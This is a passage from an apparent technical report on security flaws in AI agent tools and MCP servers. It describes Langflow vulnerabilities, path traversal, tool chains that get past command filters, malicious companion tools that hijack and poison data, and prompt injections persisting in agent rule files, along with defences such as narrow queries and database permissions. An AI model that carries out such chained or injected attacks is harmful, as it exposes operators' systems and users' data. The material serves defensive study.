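Twenty-one of the 24 flaws were rated high or critical. That share is not a reliable guide to the typical severity of MCP bugs, because people are more likely to request a CVE record for a serious flaw. The mix of flaw types may also be unrepresentative, since the ToFu tests, which looked for flaws directly, found far more path traversal than command injection. The dataset is also small and already old. IBM published records for 29 flaws in Langflow alone on 29 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), though some may not involve MCP.

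### The Langflow flaws of October 2026

IBM had published a bulletin on four other Langflow flaws the day before. Two of them scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and attackers could exploit either without an account. They affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

One of the two, CVE-2026-93680, is an authentication fault, meaning Langflow did not properly establish who was making a request. Langflow's automatic login gives visitors superuser rights without a password. A note in Langflow's code recommends the setting only for development, but version 1.12.8 still had it on by default. IBM's bulletin attributes one flaw to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes made the login tokens expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anonymous callers. The bulletin does not say whether turning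 automatic login off would have protected a server.

The other, CVE-2026-110186, lets an attacker run code on the server. Langflow can offer its flows to other AI applications as MCP tools, and IBM describes the fault as exploitable through "model context protocol tool enumeration", the request an application makes to find out what tools a server offers. That request should be among the safest a client can make.

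The two faults need separate fixes. A reliable login would keep strangers out, but anyone with a stolen account could still exploit the code-execution fault. Fixing only the code-execution fault would still leave an intruder with superuser rights in a product that runs custom Python by design.

Two earlier Langflow flaws show how such faults combine. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* reports that one part of the server gave superuser access to any caller on the network, and another part, meant to validate Python code, also ran some of it. IBM scored the login flaw alone at 9.8.

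An attacker could exploit both critical October flaws by contacting the server directly, without misleading a language model, so training models to resist prompt injection would not have helped. A third flaw in the bulletin did involve a model. Someone with a low-privileged account could make Langflow's Agentic Assistant generate or submit a component that ran operating-system commands. The fourth exposed poorly protected credentials to people with an account.

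Langflow has also had an accidental flaw, in code for managing MCP connections that was not meant to let users run commands. In August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* reported that attackers with an account could do so because Langflow did not properly neutralise their input.

Version 1.13.0, which fixes the October flaws, came out on 22 October, six days before the bulletin. It turns automatic login off by default. IBM offered no workaround for servers that could not upgrade. As of 30 October, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used included six other Langflow flaws, but neither of the critical ones. Trent reports that criminals used one of Langflow's earlier flaws in ransomware attacks.

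On 3 December, Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) listed another serious flaw, which also affects version 1.13.0. It lets someone with an account read or alter data they should not have access to, so operators who upgraded in October must upgrade again.

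## File edits and chains of tools

An agent with a shell can edit files without any other tool, but many coding agents also have separate file tools, which can check a path before opening it and return a clear error when an edit cannot be applied. Although an edit only changes text, it can be dangerous because another program or another of the agent's tools may later run that text.

### How agents read and change files

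*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. It leaves out products such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose source code is not public.

A read tool takes a path and returns the file's text. Eight of the 13 agents let the model find the right file with general search programs such as `grep`, while others index the code beforehand. Whatever the agent reads enters the model's input, so a comment in a downloaded file can carry a prompt injection just as a web page can.

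Suppose the invented shop wants to offer free delivery on orders from 40 euros instead of 50. The model can ask for one piece of text to replace another:

```json
{
  "name": "replace_text",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "website/delivery.py",
    "old": "FREE_DELIVERY_FROM = 50",
    "new": "FREE_DELIVERY_FROM = 40"
  }
}
```

The handler opens the file, finds the old text, replaces it with the new text and saves the result. If the old text is missing or appears twice, a well-designed handler changes nothing and returns an error. Rombaut counts five agents with this interface or a close equivalent, and attributes its popularity to models making fewer mistakes with exact matches than with line numbers or conventional patches. Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode have similar tools.

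The model could also write out the whole file again, but any line it fails to copy is lost. Or it could write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, along with a few unchanged lines to show where the change goes.

An agent called Agentless has a mode in which the edit tool returns the same success message to every call. The surrounding program collects the edits and applies them after the conversation, so the model gets no feedback on whether an edit worked.

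| Agent | Tools the model can call | How it changes files |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | The model writes edits in one of 13 text formats, and Aider applies them |
| mini-swe-agent | 1 | Shell commands |
| OpenHands | 9 or more | Text replacement |
| Codex CLI | About 20 or more | A patch tool |
| Cline | 27 or more | Whole-file writes and text replacement |
| Moatless Tools | Up to 37, typically about 15 | Text replacement, among others |

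The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. In every agent where the model chooses its own actions, the model can read, search, edit and execute, and mini-swe-agent's model does all four through one shell tool. Aider's model has no tools, but Aider writes the model's code into the project's files.

Some agents give their model different tools at different stages. AutoCodeRover's model has eight read-only tools while it looks for the cause of a bug. Prometheus gives its model five file tools for editing, and only a command tool for checking the finished repair.

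All three arguments of `replace_text` are strings. The handler can do little to restrict the new text, because a tool for programmers has to accept almost any program, but it can restrict the path much more strictly.

### Keeping a path inside a folder

Suppose the shop's agent may use only the folder `/shop/parcels`. The text of a path does not always show where it leads. In the simplest form of path traversal, a path starts in the parcels folder, goes up to the parent folder and ends among the customer records. A path can also pass through a symbolic link, a special file that points to another file or folder. A program that opens the link gets the target, so a link inside the parcels folder can lead to any file that the handler's account can open.

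A sound check therefore has several steps:

1. Work out where the requested path really leads, following every link and every step up.
2. Work out the permitted folder's real location in the same way.
3. Compare the two locations folder by folder.
4. Open the file at the location just checked, or refuse the request if any step failed.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A handler that compares characters instead of folders would accept `/shop/parcels-private`, a separate folder, because its name starts with `/shop/parcels`. The handler also cannot work out the location of a file that does not exist yet, so it has to check the folder that will hold it. If another program can swap a file for a link after the check, the handler may open something it never examined.

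### Two flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's reference server for files had two of these weaknesses. According to the copy of its documentation in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, it can read, write, move and search files, but only in folders that the user or the application has listed. Beber's *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to reach files outside those folders.

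The first, CVE-2025-53110, came from the character-by-character comparison. An attacker who could influence the tool calls could read and change files in any folder whose path began with the path of a permitted folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) classes it as path traversal and rates its severity 7.3 out of 10.

The second, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives it the same score, but it reached further because a link can point anywhere on the computer. The server's first check correctly rejected links that led outside, but the code treated the rejection as an ordinary error and moved on to a weaker check meant for files that did not exist yet. The weaker check examined only the folder containing the link. The attacker still needed a way to place a link where the server would accept it.

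Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, the day they were discovered. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July. The official records disagree about which version under the older numbering was the first safe one. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* gives 0.6.4, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) give 0.6.3. Version 2025.7.1 has both fixes.

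During one test, Claude called the server's tool for listing permitted folders, then remarked that the access it had already gained to another folder might be a security vulnerability. The server has to prevent such a mistake, even though a model may notice it.

The mistake is fairly common, as ToFu found 64 path traversal bugs in other servers. But reference servers need particular care because other developers may copy their code.

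The filesystem server can receive its list of permitted folders from the application at runtime, through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) feature called Roots. The July version of the MCP specification deprecates Roots and suggests passing folders through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. A tool parameter is riskier if the model fills it in, because a prompt injection can then influence which folder is permitted as well as what is requested. An administrator who wants a firm boundary should set it in the server's configuration, where the model can't change it.

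### What a file can do after the call

Unlike a weather lookup, which is over when the handler returns its result, a file edit may have its main effect days later, when another program opens the file.

The file may be a program or may cause one to start. The server's tools could only handle files, but Beber used the link flaw to write a file that macOS reads when someone logs in. At the next login, the computer opened the Calculator. An attacker could have used the same method to run a malicious program.

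In a coding agent, the delay can be a few seconds. After its model writes an edit, Aider checks the code, runs the project's tests and sends any errors back to the model. The tests run the edited code, and the model may have just written the tests too. Aider's model can therefore get its own code to run without having any tools.

A file may also contain settings. OpenCode loads custom tools from configuration folders, so a new file there can give the agent a new tool. Other programs have settings that determine which server they contact or which commands they run at startup.

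Finally, the agent may treat the file as instructions. Many coding agents start by reading a file of standing rules. Rombaut's example is a file named `CLAUDE.md`, containing a rule to run the tests before committing any change. OpenCode can also load "skills", which are files with instructions for a particular kind of task. If a prompt injection on a web page leads an agent to add a line to one of these files, that line will look like one of the developer's own rules in later sessions, even if the page no longer exists.

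Path confinement prevents few of these effects, because a project's folder usually contains its tests, settings and instruction files. A handler could refuse to change such files, but developers often want an agent to write tests or update settings. The program that later uses a file may also have more rights than the tool that wrote it. For example, an agent might write a script in a sandbox that a developer then runs on a laptop with access to customer records.

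Undoing an edit has limits for the same reason. Cline saves the state of the project's files in a separate Git repository after every tool call, so that the user can restore an earlier version. But restoring the files can't recall an email that a script sent in the meantime.

### Tools that look safe alone

Zha and colleagues illustrate the danger with two tools on one server. One, `execute_command`, runs shell commands but rejects any that contain forbidden words, such as the usual command for deleting files. The other, `write_file`, saves text to a file. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script that deletes files, then run it with `execute_command`. The command contains only the script's name, so it passes the check.

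A longer list of forbidden words would not help, because the handler checks the command and never opens the script. Someone reviewing the tools separately might approve both. A program that traces calls through source code would find no connection between them, since neither handler calls the other. The model or the attacker connects them while the agent is running, by passing text through the file.

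Most coding agents are meant to write programs and then run them. This combination becomes a flaw when someone relies on the list of forbidden words as protection. Separating the tools by stage, as in Prometheus, does not prevent the problem. Its model cannot run commands while editing, but the edited files are still there when the command tool becomes available.

A chain can also do harm without running any code. In another of Zha and colleagues' examples, a browser server has tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. An agent can use the first two to open an attacker's page and its upload form, and the third to send the page a private file from the computer. This is easy to miss because the first two tools seem to affect only the browser and the third looks like ordinary file selection. The researchers confirmed the attack in a sandbox and reported it to the vendor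 of a widely used browser server. The vendor first called it out of scope, but about two weeks later changed how the upload tool handles paths.

### SCAN-MCP

Zha and colleagues built a program called SCAN-MCP to find out how common such combinations are. Between April and July 2025, they collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools.

SCAN-MCP first uses a language model to match each tool with its handler, and checks the match against the source code. It then extracts the relevant code, and the model labels where outside input enters the tool and which sensitive operations the tool performs, such as writing a file or running a command. For each ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, or make the second possible. Fixed rules then select the plausible chains, which must start with a tool that accepts untrusted input, end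 with one that can affect the server or the network, and have at most four tools.

The researchers distinguish three levels of certainty. A candidate is a flow or chain that passes the rules. It becomes a reported finding when the model has sketched an attack and predicted a visible effect, such as a new file. It becomes a confirmed finding only when a person carries out the attack in a sandbox and observes that effect. The total of 27,123 counts reported findings, which are predictions, most of them untested.

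The researchers did test every report on a random sample of 100 servers, chosen to reflect the mix of programming languages and sources:

| Type of report | All 10,121 servers | 100 sampled servers | Confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 (83%) |

The 83% rate cannot reliably be applied to the full total, which would give about 22,400 real flaws, because the sample differs from the whole collection. The sample produced 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and chains made up 13% of its reports instead of 31%. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 that the researchers tested. Several reports can also describe the same defect. Grouping similar reports reduces the total to 25,511, but the researchers have not established how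 many separate defects those groups represent.

One of the confirmed cases that Zha and colleagues describe may not be a "flaw" in the sense of a developer's mistake. The tool runs any shell command without restriction, which is dangerous, but many operators would install it precisely because it runs commands.

Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may still describe real flaws, because the researchers could not always set up the login or storage service that an attack needed. SCAN-MCP's filters also discard real flaws. With the filters for weak evidence switched off, it produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and the researchers confirmed 168 of them, 44 more than with the filters on. Eight of the additional flaws were chains.

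The 19 confirmed chains, found on nine of the 100 servers, are the most valuable part of the study. For each chain, the researchers also tried the final tool alone, from the same starting state and with the same attacker's rights. The harmful effect never appeared, even when they repeated calls and varied the inputs, so testing only the final tools would have missed all 19. Two of the three existing scanners in the comparison reported many single-tool problems, but none of the three reported a chain. The language model that SCAN-MCP uses for its reasoning found six when given only the raw code.

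The researchers called the tools directly, so they tested what a server permits, not whether a prompt injection would get a model to make the calls. SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time, whereas an AI application merges the tools of all its servers into one list. A server with 9 tools has 72 ordered pairs of tools, and one with 22 has 462. An agent connected to both has 930, including 396 that cross from one server to the other and that neither server's developer can review alone.

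### ChainFuzzer

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complete agents would carry out such chains. It covered 20 popular open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and Langflow, with 998 tools in total. Every agent used GPT-5.1.

In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable, but together they run a stranger's text as a program. The tools may pass data directly, as when a search returns an address for the download tool, or through something they share, such as a file, a database record or a cache.

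ChainFuzzer first searches the tools' code for tools whose input can reach a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It found 199 such tools. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input, which gave 2,388 possible chains. For each chain, a language model writes a request that should make the agent call those tools in order. If the agent does something else, ChainFuzzer uses the record of its calls to revise the request. It kept the 2,213 requests that worked five times in a row. Finally, it introduces harmful input and checks whether the risky operation receives it.

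This produced 365 confirmed vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. When the researchers switched off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only 63. The harmful input reached these kinds of operation:

| Operation | From the user | From outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Request to a web address | 44 | 53 | 97 |
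| Generated code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Template that can contain code | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| **Total** | 225 | 140 | 365 |

In the 225 cases in the first column, the attacker is the agent's own user. This is a serious problem for a company that hosts an agent for the public, since a customer could attack the company's computers. It matters much less to someone running the agent on their own laptop, who could run the same command anyway. The 140 cases with outside content are closer to indirect prompt injection. They are the majority only among web requests, probably because agents often follow addresses they find in other people's text.

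Chains made up only 15% of the confirmed flaws in SCAN-MCP's sample. The difference may come partly from system size, because these applications averaged 50 tools and the MCP servers about nine. The counting method probably contributes too. All 365 vulnerabilities end in one of 199 tools, so some tools account for more than one. Developers could block several routes to such a tool at once by restricting what it accepts, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

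The results do not measure how often an agent would take these routes in ordinary use. The researchers wrote requests to produce each chain, and even so, the first version of a request succeeded in only 27% of runs. They also treated the model's refusals as an obstacle to testing rather than as a defence, so the counts describe what the tools allow when the model offers no protection.

### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

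In both of those studies, the tools were legitimate and the attacker supplied the input. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) considers an agent that already has one malicious tool among its legitimate ones. This can happen because developers often import tools in bundles, and many public collections have little vetting.

The malicious tool's description presents it as useful alongside a particular tool, for instance for preparing that tool's input or checking its output. The model then calls the malicious tool just before or after its target, which Li and colleagues call hijacking. Unlike the tool poisoning described earlier, this doesn't require the description to contain any instruction to misuse another tool. The malicious tool can then collect data by listing it as a parameter, which the model fills in from what other tools have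 returned. It can also alter the data that passes through it. Li and colleagues call these harvesting and polluting. One of their test tools was described as validating financial data, but it raised the share prices by 10%.

The researchers built Chord, a program that creates a malicious companion for any tool and tests it in a working agent. They started with 281 tools from LangChain and a similar framework, LlamaIndex, and tested the 66 they could set up without great difficulty or expense. For each attack, Chord ran five tasks with the companion designed to run before its target and five with it designed to run after. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

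| Attack | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Hijacking | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting | 48 (73%) |
| Polluting | 45 (68%) |

Hijacking usually succeeded far more often than the required one round in five. Among the tools it affected, the median success rate was 100% in both frameworks when the companion ran before its target. When the companion ran afterwards, the median was 60% for LangChain and 80% for LlamaIndex. Polluting was less reliable, and half of the affected LangChain and LlamaIndex tools were polluted in at least two rounds out of five.

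These tests used GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues tried the LangChain companions with other models, hijacking before the target worked in 57.9% of attempts with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o. The weakest model often failed to call the tools in the right order. The researchers conclude that better reasoning makes a model more susceptible, because it can infer why one tool would need the other. Three models are little evidence for this, especially as GPT-4o also wrote the malicious descriptions and may have produced wording that works particularly well on itself. All three are well behind today's leading models, which might act on the false claim more reliably or be more likely to reject it.

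Four existing defences against prompt injection or data leaks made little difference. On a sample of ten tools, hijacking before the target succeeded in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one, depending on the defence. Three of the four did not reduce hijacking after the target. Most of these defences look for text that does not belong in the task, but a fake price validator returns the same kind of output as a real one, with the wrong prices.

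## Limiting what a tool call can express

A defence that scans for suspicious text has to recognise each attack, and a fake price validator contains little that looks suspicious. Developers can also change the interface so that the model cannot write a harmful call. For example, the shop's `get_order_status` cannot delete an order, whatever order number the model supplies. A narrow interface limits what an attacker can do through the agent, but also what the agent can do for its user.

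### Predefined and free-form queries in one toolkit

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, one of the five projects with the request forgery flaw, is an open-source MCP server that offers both declarative and executable tools. Its introductory page, Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* (2026), presents ready-made tools such as `execute_sql` as a way for programmers to explore a database from their code editor. For agents in production, it offers a framework in which developers define their own queries. The shop's order lookup could look like this:

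```yaml
kind: tool
name: get_order_status
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-database
description: Look up the status of one of the customer's orders.
statement: |
  SELECT status FROM orders
  WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2
parameters:
  - name: order_number
    type: integer
    description: The number of the order
    minValue: 1
  - name: customer_id
    type: string
    description: Filled in from the login
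    authServices:
      - name: shop-login
        field: sub
```

The model supplies only the order number. According to Google's documentation for this tool type, *postgres-sql*, the Toolbox runs the query as a prepared statement and passes the parameters separately, which prevents SQL injection.

Ordinary parameters can only stand for values. A developer who wants the model to choose a table or column needs a template parameter, which the Toolbox pastes into the query text before preparing the statement. This makes SQL injection possible again. MCP Toolbox's *Tools* warns about the risk and advises developers to attach a list of permitted values to the parameter. With such a list, a reporting tool could let the model group orders by month, courier or country without letting it write any SQL.

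The Toolbox's free-form tool for MySQL takes a single argument, the SQL statement. MCP Toolbox's *mysql-execute-sql* describes the tool as intended for assistants that help developers under human supervision and warns that it "shouldn't be used for production agents". Google Cloud also runs a managed service with its own SQL tool. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, one call to that tool can contain several statements and also names the project, the database instance and sometimes the database. Google Cloud also documents a read-only variant with optional fields for the database user and the stored secret that holds the user's password. Unless the application fills in these fields itself, the model chooses where to connect as well as what to run.

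| Kind of tool | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Predefined query, with the customer taken from the login | The order number |
| Predefined query with ordinary parameters | The order number and the customer |
| Predefined query with a template parameter and a list of permitted values | Values, and which of the listed tables or columns to use |
| Predefined query with an unrestricted template parameter | Values and part of the query's text |
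| Free-form SQL | The whole statement |
| Google Cloud's managed SQL tool | One or more statements, and the project, instance and database |

Predefined queries are also easier to review. Nanonets' agent documentation, *postgres execute query*, recommends them for any production lookup because someone can check the SQL once, during configuration.

### Permitted values and the user's identity

The Toolbox can check a parameter's type and can also check its value against a list of permitted values, a list of excluded values or a pattern. For numbers, it can set a minimum and maximum. Lists of permitted values are common in tool interfaces, and Cohere's *parameter types in tool use* explains how to define them for the company's models.

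Google's sample tool for looking up flights uses none of these checks. The description given to the model specifies that a flight number has one to four digits, but the parameter accepts any string. This does little harm, because a query with an impossible flight number finds no flight. A similar gap in a refund tool could cost money. If the shop sets a maximum of 50 euros per refund, the Toolbox will reject a refund of 5,000 euros, but it won't reject 100 refunds of 50 euros each. Preventing those requires code that keeps a running total.

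In the order lookup, the Toolbox gets `customer_id` from an ID token, a signed statement of the user's identity that the application sends with the request. It accepts no value for this parameter from the model. The official C# SDK for the Model Context Protocol supports the same design by passing the caller's identity from the login directly to the tool's handler. With this protection, a business could safely offer its customers a tool like Bogliolo's `customer_account_summary`, which otherwise summarises the account of any customer the model names.

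Requiring a login does not limit which records a tool returns. Google's *AuthServices* distinguishes between authorised invocation, in which the Toolbox rejects calls without a valid token, and authenticated parameters such as `customer_id`. The Toolbox's sample of authorised invocation is a tool that returns every flight in a table to any logged-in user. If the table held orders, each customer could read every other customer's orders.

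The token must also belong to the customer the agent is acting for. If the application logs in to the Toolbox with one shared account, the handler gets the same identity for every customer. Even with the correct customer's token, a prompt injection might still get the agent to cancel one of that customer's orders.

### Malformed calls and wrong calls

Cohere's interface has a strict setting that guarantees every tool call follows its schema, according to Cohere's *Parameter types for tool use (function calling)*. But a call can fit the schema and still be wrong, as when a customer asks to cancel order 1024 and the agent cancels order 1042.

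Sigdel and Baral (March 2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, counted the two kinds of error separately. They gave a model the same tools in three ways: with prose documentation, with a JSON schema, and with a JSON schema plus error messages that identified the faulty field. They generated the prose and the schema from the same source so that both contained the same information.

The tools could search logs, read measurements and files, run tests and apply patches in a simulated software project. The model had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose or fix a fault. Sigdel and Baral used eight tasks and ran each combination three times, leaving 276 runs after they excluded 12 that timed out.

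| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed calls that were unproductive or wrong for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by 31%. Unproductive calls more than tripled, but only well-formed calls can count as unproductive, so a model that writes more of them has more chances to write an unproductive one. The increase therefore doesn't show that schemas made the model's decisions worse. Step limits averaged seven, so if the model used every step for a call, it wrote about 1.6 well-formed calls per run with prose and 3.3 with schemas. In both cases, about nine in ten of those calls failed or were unproductive.

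The only model tested was Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and solved none of the tasks. The results therefore cannot show how often a leading model would make either kind of error. The detailed error messages may have made no difference because the model was too weak to use them.

Errors in well-formed calls matter more for security. Sigdel and Baral's experiment had no attacker, and most of the bad calls only wasted a step. An attacker who plants a prompt injection wants the agent to write a valid call with harmful values, and a schema cannot check whether the customer asked to cancel an order.

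### What narrow tools cost

A fixed query can only answer the question it was written for. *Designing SQL Tools for AI Agents*, an article by Arcade, which sells tools for agents, distinguishes operational tools from exploratory ones. Operational tools have a well-defined job and can even change data safely, while exploratory tools must handle questions that nobody anticipated. The order lookup is operational. The shop manager's question about undelivered orders in October was exploratory the first time, but if the manager asks it every month, a programmer can write a tool that takes the month as a parameter.

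Someone has to write and maintain a query, a description and tests for each such tool. If the shop renames a column, every predefined query that uses it will fail until a programmer updates the query. An agent with free-form SQL could look up the new name and continue.

Broader parameters can keep the number of tools down. A single reporting tool with four permitted measures and five permitted groupings covers 20 kinds of report. The programmer has to consider all 20, because some may reveal more than intended. For example, average delivery time by country is probably harmless, but the same figure grouped by customer is information about individuals. Badly designed tools can also make an agent less accurate, as Bogliolo's third set did.

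Every tool definition also takes up part of the model's input, as Dunkel's estimate for DADL's registry illustrates. The Toolbox lets a developer group tools into toolsets and load only the group an agent needs. The customer assistant could load the order tools without the manager's reports. But toolsets are mainly for organising and loading tools, so the shop would still need login checks on the reports.

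Finally, a task may need many narrow calls, one after another. A single script can replace them, but free-form code lets the model do much more.

### ToolPro, a restricted language for tool programs

*Beyond Static Endpoints*, published by researchers at Peking University in June 2026, describes a compromise called ToolPro. The model writes a small program that can use loops, conditions and stored results, but the program can affect the outside world only by calling the service's existing endpoints. It cannot open files or make network connections of its own. Each call must declare its effect as READ or WRITE, and ToolPro checks the declaration against the service's label for that endpoint.

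The model writes the program in Rust, a general programming language, and sends it to the server. The server rewrites it into the restricted form, rejects anything that doesn't fit, compiles it and runs it in a sandbox. If the program fails, ToolPro uses the error message to repair it and retries, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, the agent goes back to making one call at a time.

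Retrying is risky if the first attempt has already changed something. If a program cancels an order and then crashes, running a repaired version from the start would send the cancellation again. ToolPro therefore records the result of every completed WRITE call, and when the repaired program reaches the same call, it returns the recorded result without contacting the service. It repeats READ calls freely. If the repair changes the arguments or order of writes that have already happened, ToolPro stops and falls back to single calls.

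The researchers compared ToolPro with an agent that made one call at a time in three open-source applications, for notes, database content and file storage. On three complex tasks, such as finding a customer's pending order and replacing its items, ToolPro reduced the average time from 30.2 to 17.9 seconds and raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93. On a fourth task that involved two services, the time fell from 52.7 to 24.5 seconds, the client sent 96.1% less data, and accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.80. The researchers generally averaged five runs, so this last increase in accuracy was probably from one successful run to four.

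ToolPro estimates whether a program is worth writing. For a task with N calls, the estimated saving is:

```
time saved = (N - 1) × (network delay + model's decision time) - time to build the program
```

In one test with ten calls, writing and compiling the program took about 12.7 seconds. If each separate call adds 2 seconds of network delay and decision time, a program with ten calls avoids 18 seconds of this delay and finishes about 5 seconds sooner. With five calls it avoids 8 seconds, so separate calls are faster. The same pattern appeared in a task with eight calls as the network delay varied. At a delay of 1 millisecond, separate calls took 14.5 seconds and a program took 15.5. At 2 seconds, separate calls took 30.5 seconds and a program took 17.5.

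These experiments measured speed and reliability, and included no attacks. If the sandbox works, the restricted language should stop a program from reading the server's files or connecting directly to outside computers. The endpoints determine what else the program can do. If one accepts free-form SQL, the model can put any query in the argument, however simple the surrounding program is.

ToolPro also assumes that the effect labels are correct. If a service labels an endpoint READ although it changes data, a retry may repeat the change. Correct labels prevent duplicate writes but not unwanted ones. For example, a loop could cancel every order once when the user didn't want any cancelled. An operator could also reject any program with a WRITE call when the task is only to produce a report. The programs might be hard for a person to check quickly, since a sample had a median of 70 lines for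 four tool calls.

### Security guidance in tool descriptions

All of these designs require changing the tool or the software that runs it. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead changed only the tool descriptions given to the model and left the server's code alone.

The researchers first surveyed 100 MCP servers, chosen by popularity on GitHub and then screened by hand. These servers had 1,856 tools. About 65% of the tool descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, 28% added practical constraints such as input requirements, and 7% included security restrictions or warnings against misuse. Only 1.8% of the tools had security guidance in their parameter descriptions.

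They also collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from reports on GitHub. In 43 of them (81%), outside input reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks:

| Kind of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 |
| Path traversal | 9 |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| SQL injection | 2 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 |
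| DNS rebinding | 4 |

The researchers call the first five rows "taint-style". Command injection makes up half of this collection, although it was rare among the bugs that ToFu found by testing. The total depends on definitions. He et al. searched for CVE records over much the same period and got a similar number of initial results, but attributed only 11 flaws to servers.

Fixing a flaw took an average of 37 days after its disclosure. Unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when data collection ended. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code across three files, although a few large rewrites could account for much of that. Four of the 41 fixes the researchers examined left the flaw exploitable. For example, one server that converts web pages to text began blocking private network addresses, but a user pointed out that the check was easy to bypass.

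Shi, Fu and colleagues built SpellSmith to protect such servers without changing their code. It uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which sensitive operations the tool performs and which parameters could carry hostile input. It then adds a warning to the description that lists the likely weaknesses and gives a policy on which requests to refuse. In a second step, called reflection, the model checks whether each call's arguments suit the user's request and the tool's purpose before the orchestrator runs the call.

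They tested SpellSmith with 792 malicious prompts based on the 53 vulnerabilities, using GPT-4o. The figures are attack success rates:

| Text added to the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong weakness | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both parts switched on, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Reflection alone was more effective than SpellSmith's warning alone. The warning about the wrong weakness was nearly as effective as the correct one and much more effective than the general warning. This suggests that a specific warning makes the model more cautious about the whole tool, even when its details are wrong.

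More caution could also lead the model to refuse legitimate requests, but the tests included none, so a model that refused every call would have scored a perfect 0%. The harm to normal use is therefore unknown, and it could be large for a tool such as a code interpreter, where ordinary requests resemble attacks. The warnings also lengthen the model's input. In the survey, basic descriptions averaged 15 tokens and those with security guidance averaged 264. Expanding 50 basic descriptions to that length would add about 12,500 tokens, and reflection would add further processing for each call.

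The evaluation also covered only attacks in the user's own input, not attacks in a web page or document that the agent retrieved. It used ten known strategies for getting around a model's safety training, but an attacker who knew about SpellSmith could keep rewording a prompt until one worked. GPT-4o was the only model tested, and newer models may be better or worse at following such guidance.

Even with better evidence, guidance works only if the model follows it. The handler still accepts the same harmful values, so a single lapse by the model is enough to let one through. An attacker who can contact the server directly, as with the critical Langflow flaws, bypasses the guidance. Guidance also relies on the weight a model gives to instructions in descriptions, which tool poisoning exploits. He et al. recommend treating tool descriptions as untrusted data, and argue that MCP's baseline should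 include protections such as denying tool permissions by default, instead of leaving them optional.

Guidance may still be worth adding to a vulnerable server that has no fix yet. But an operator who cannot change the server's code can often put a check in the orchestrator, which receives every argument before the handler does. A check that rejects private network addresses may be incomplete, like the one in the web page converter, but it will reject the addresses it covers whether or not the model follows the guidance.

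## Limits enforced where the call runs

An orchestrator can reject a call before the handler receives it, and the database, operating system or remote service can reject it later. These checks do not depend on the model's judgement, so they still work after a prompt injection has succeeded. However, they work only if someone set the right limit in advance, and each layer can check only what passes through it. For example, a database can check which table a query reads, but it has no record of what the customer asked for.

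### Database accounts, columns and rows

Two of the invented shop's agents need its orders: the manager's reporting agent, which writes its own SQL, and the customer assistant. If both log in with the account that the shop's website uses, a prompt injection in either one can do whatever the website can. The shop can give each agent its own account instead. In PostgreSQL, these statements create one for the reporting agent:

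```sql
CREATE ROLE reporting_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_number, status, country, placed, delivered)
  ON orders TO reporting_agent;
```

The new account can read five columns of one table. A query for customers' addresses fails, and so does one that deletes an order. Rewording the query makes no difference, because PostgreSQL parses the query and then checks the account's rights. The failed read-only modes relied instead on a handler's prediction of what the query would do. An administrator still has to review stored functions, because PostgreSQL lets every account run them by default.

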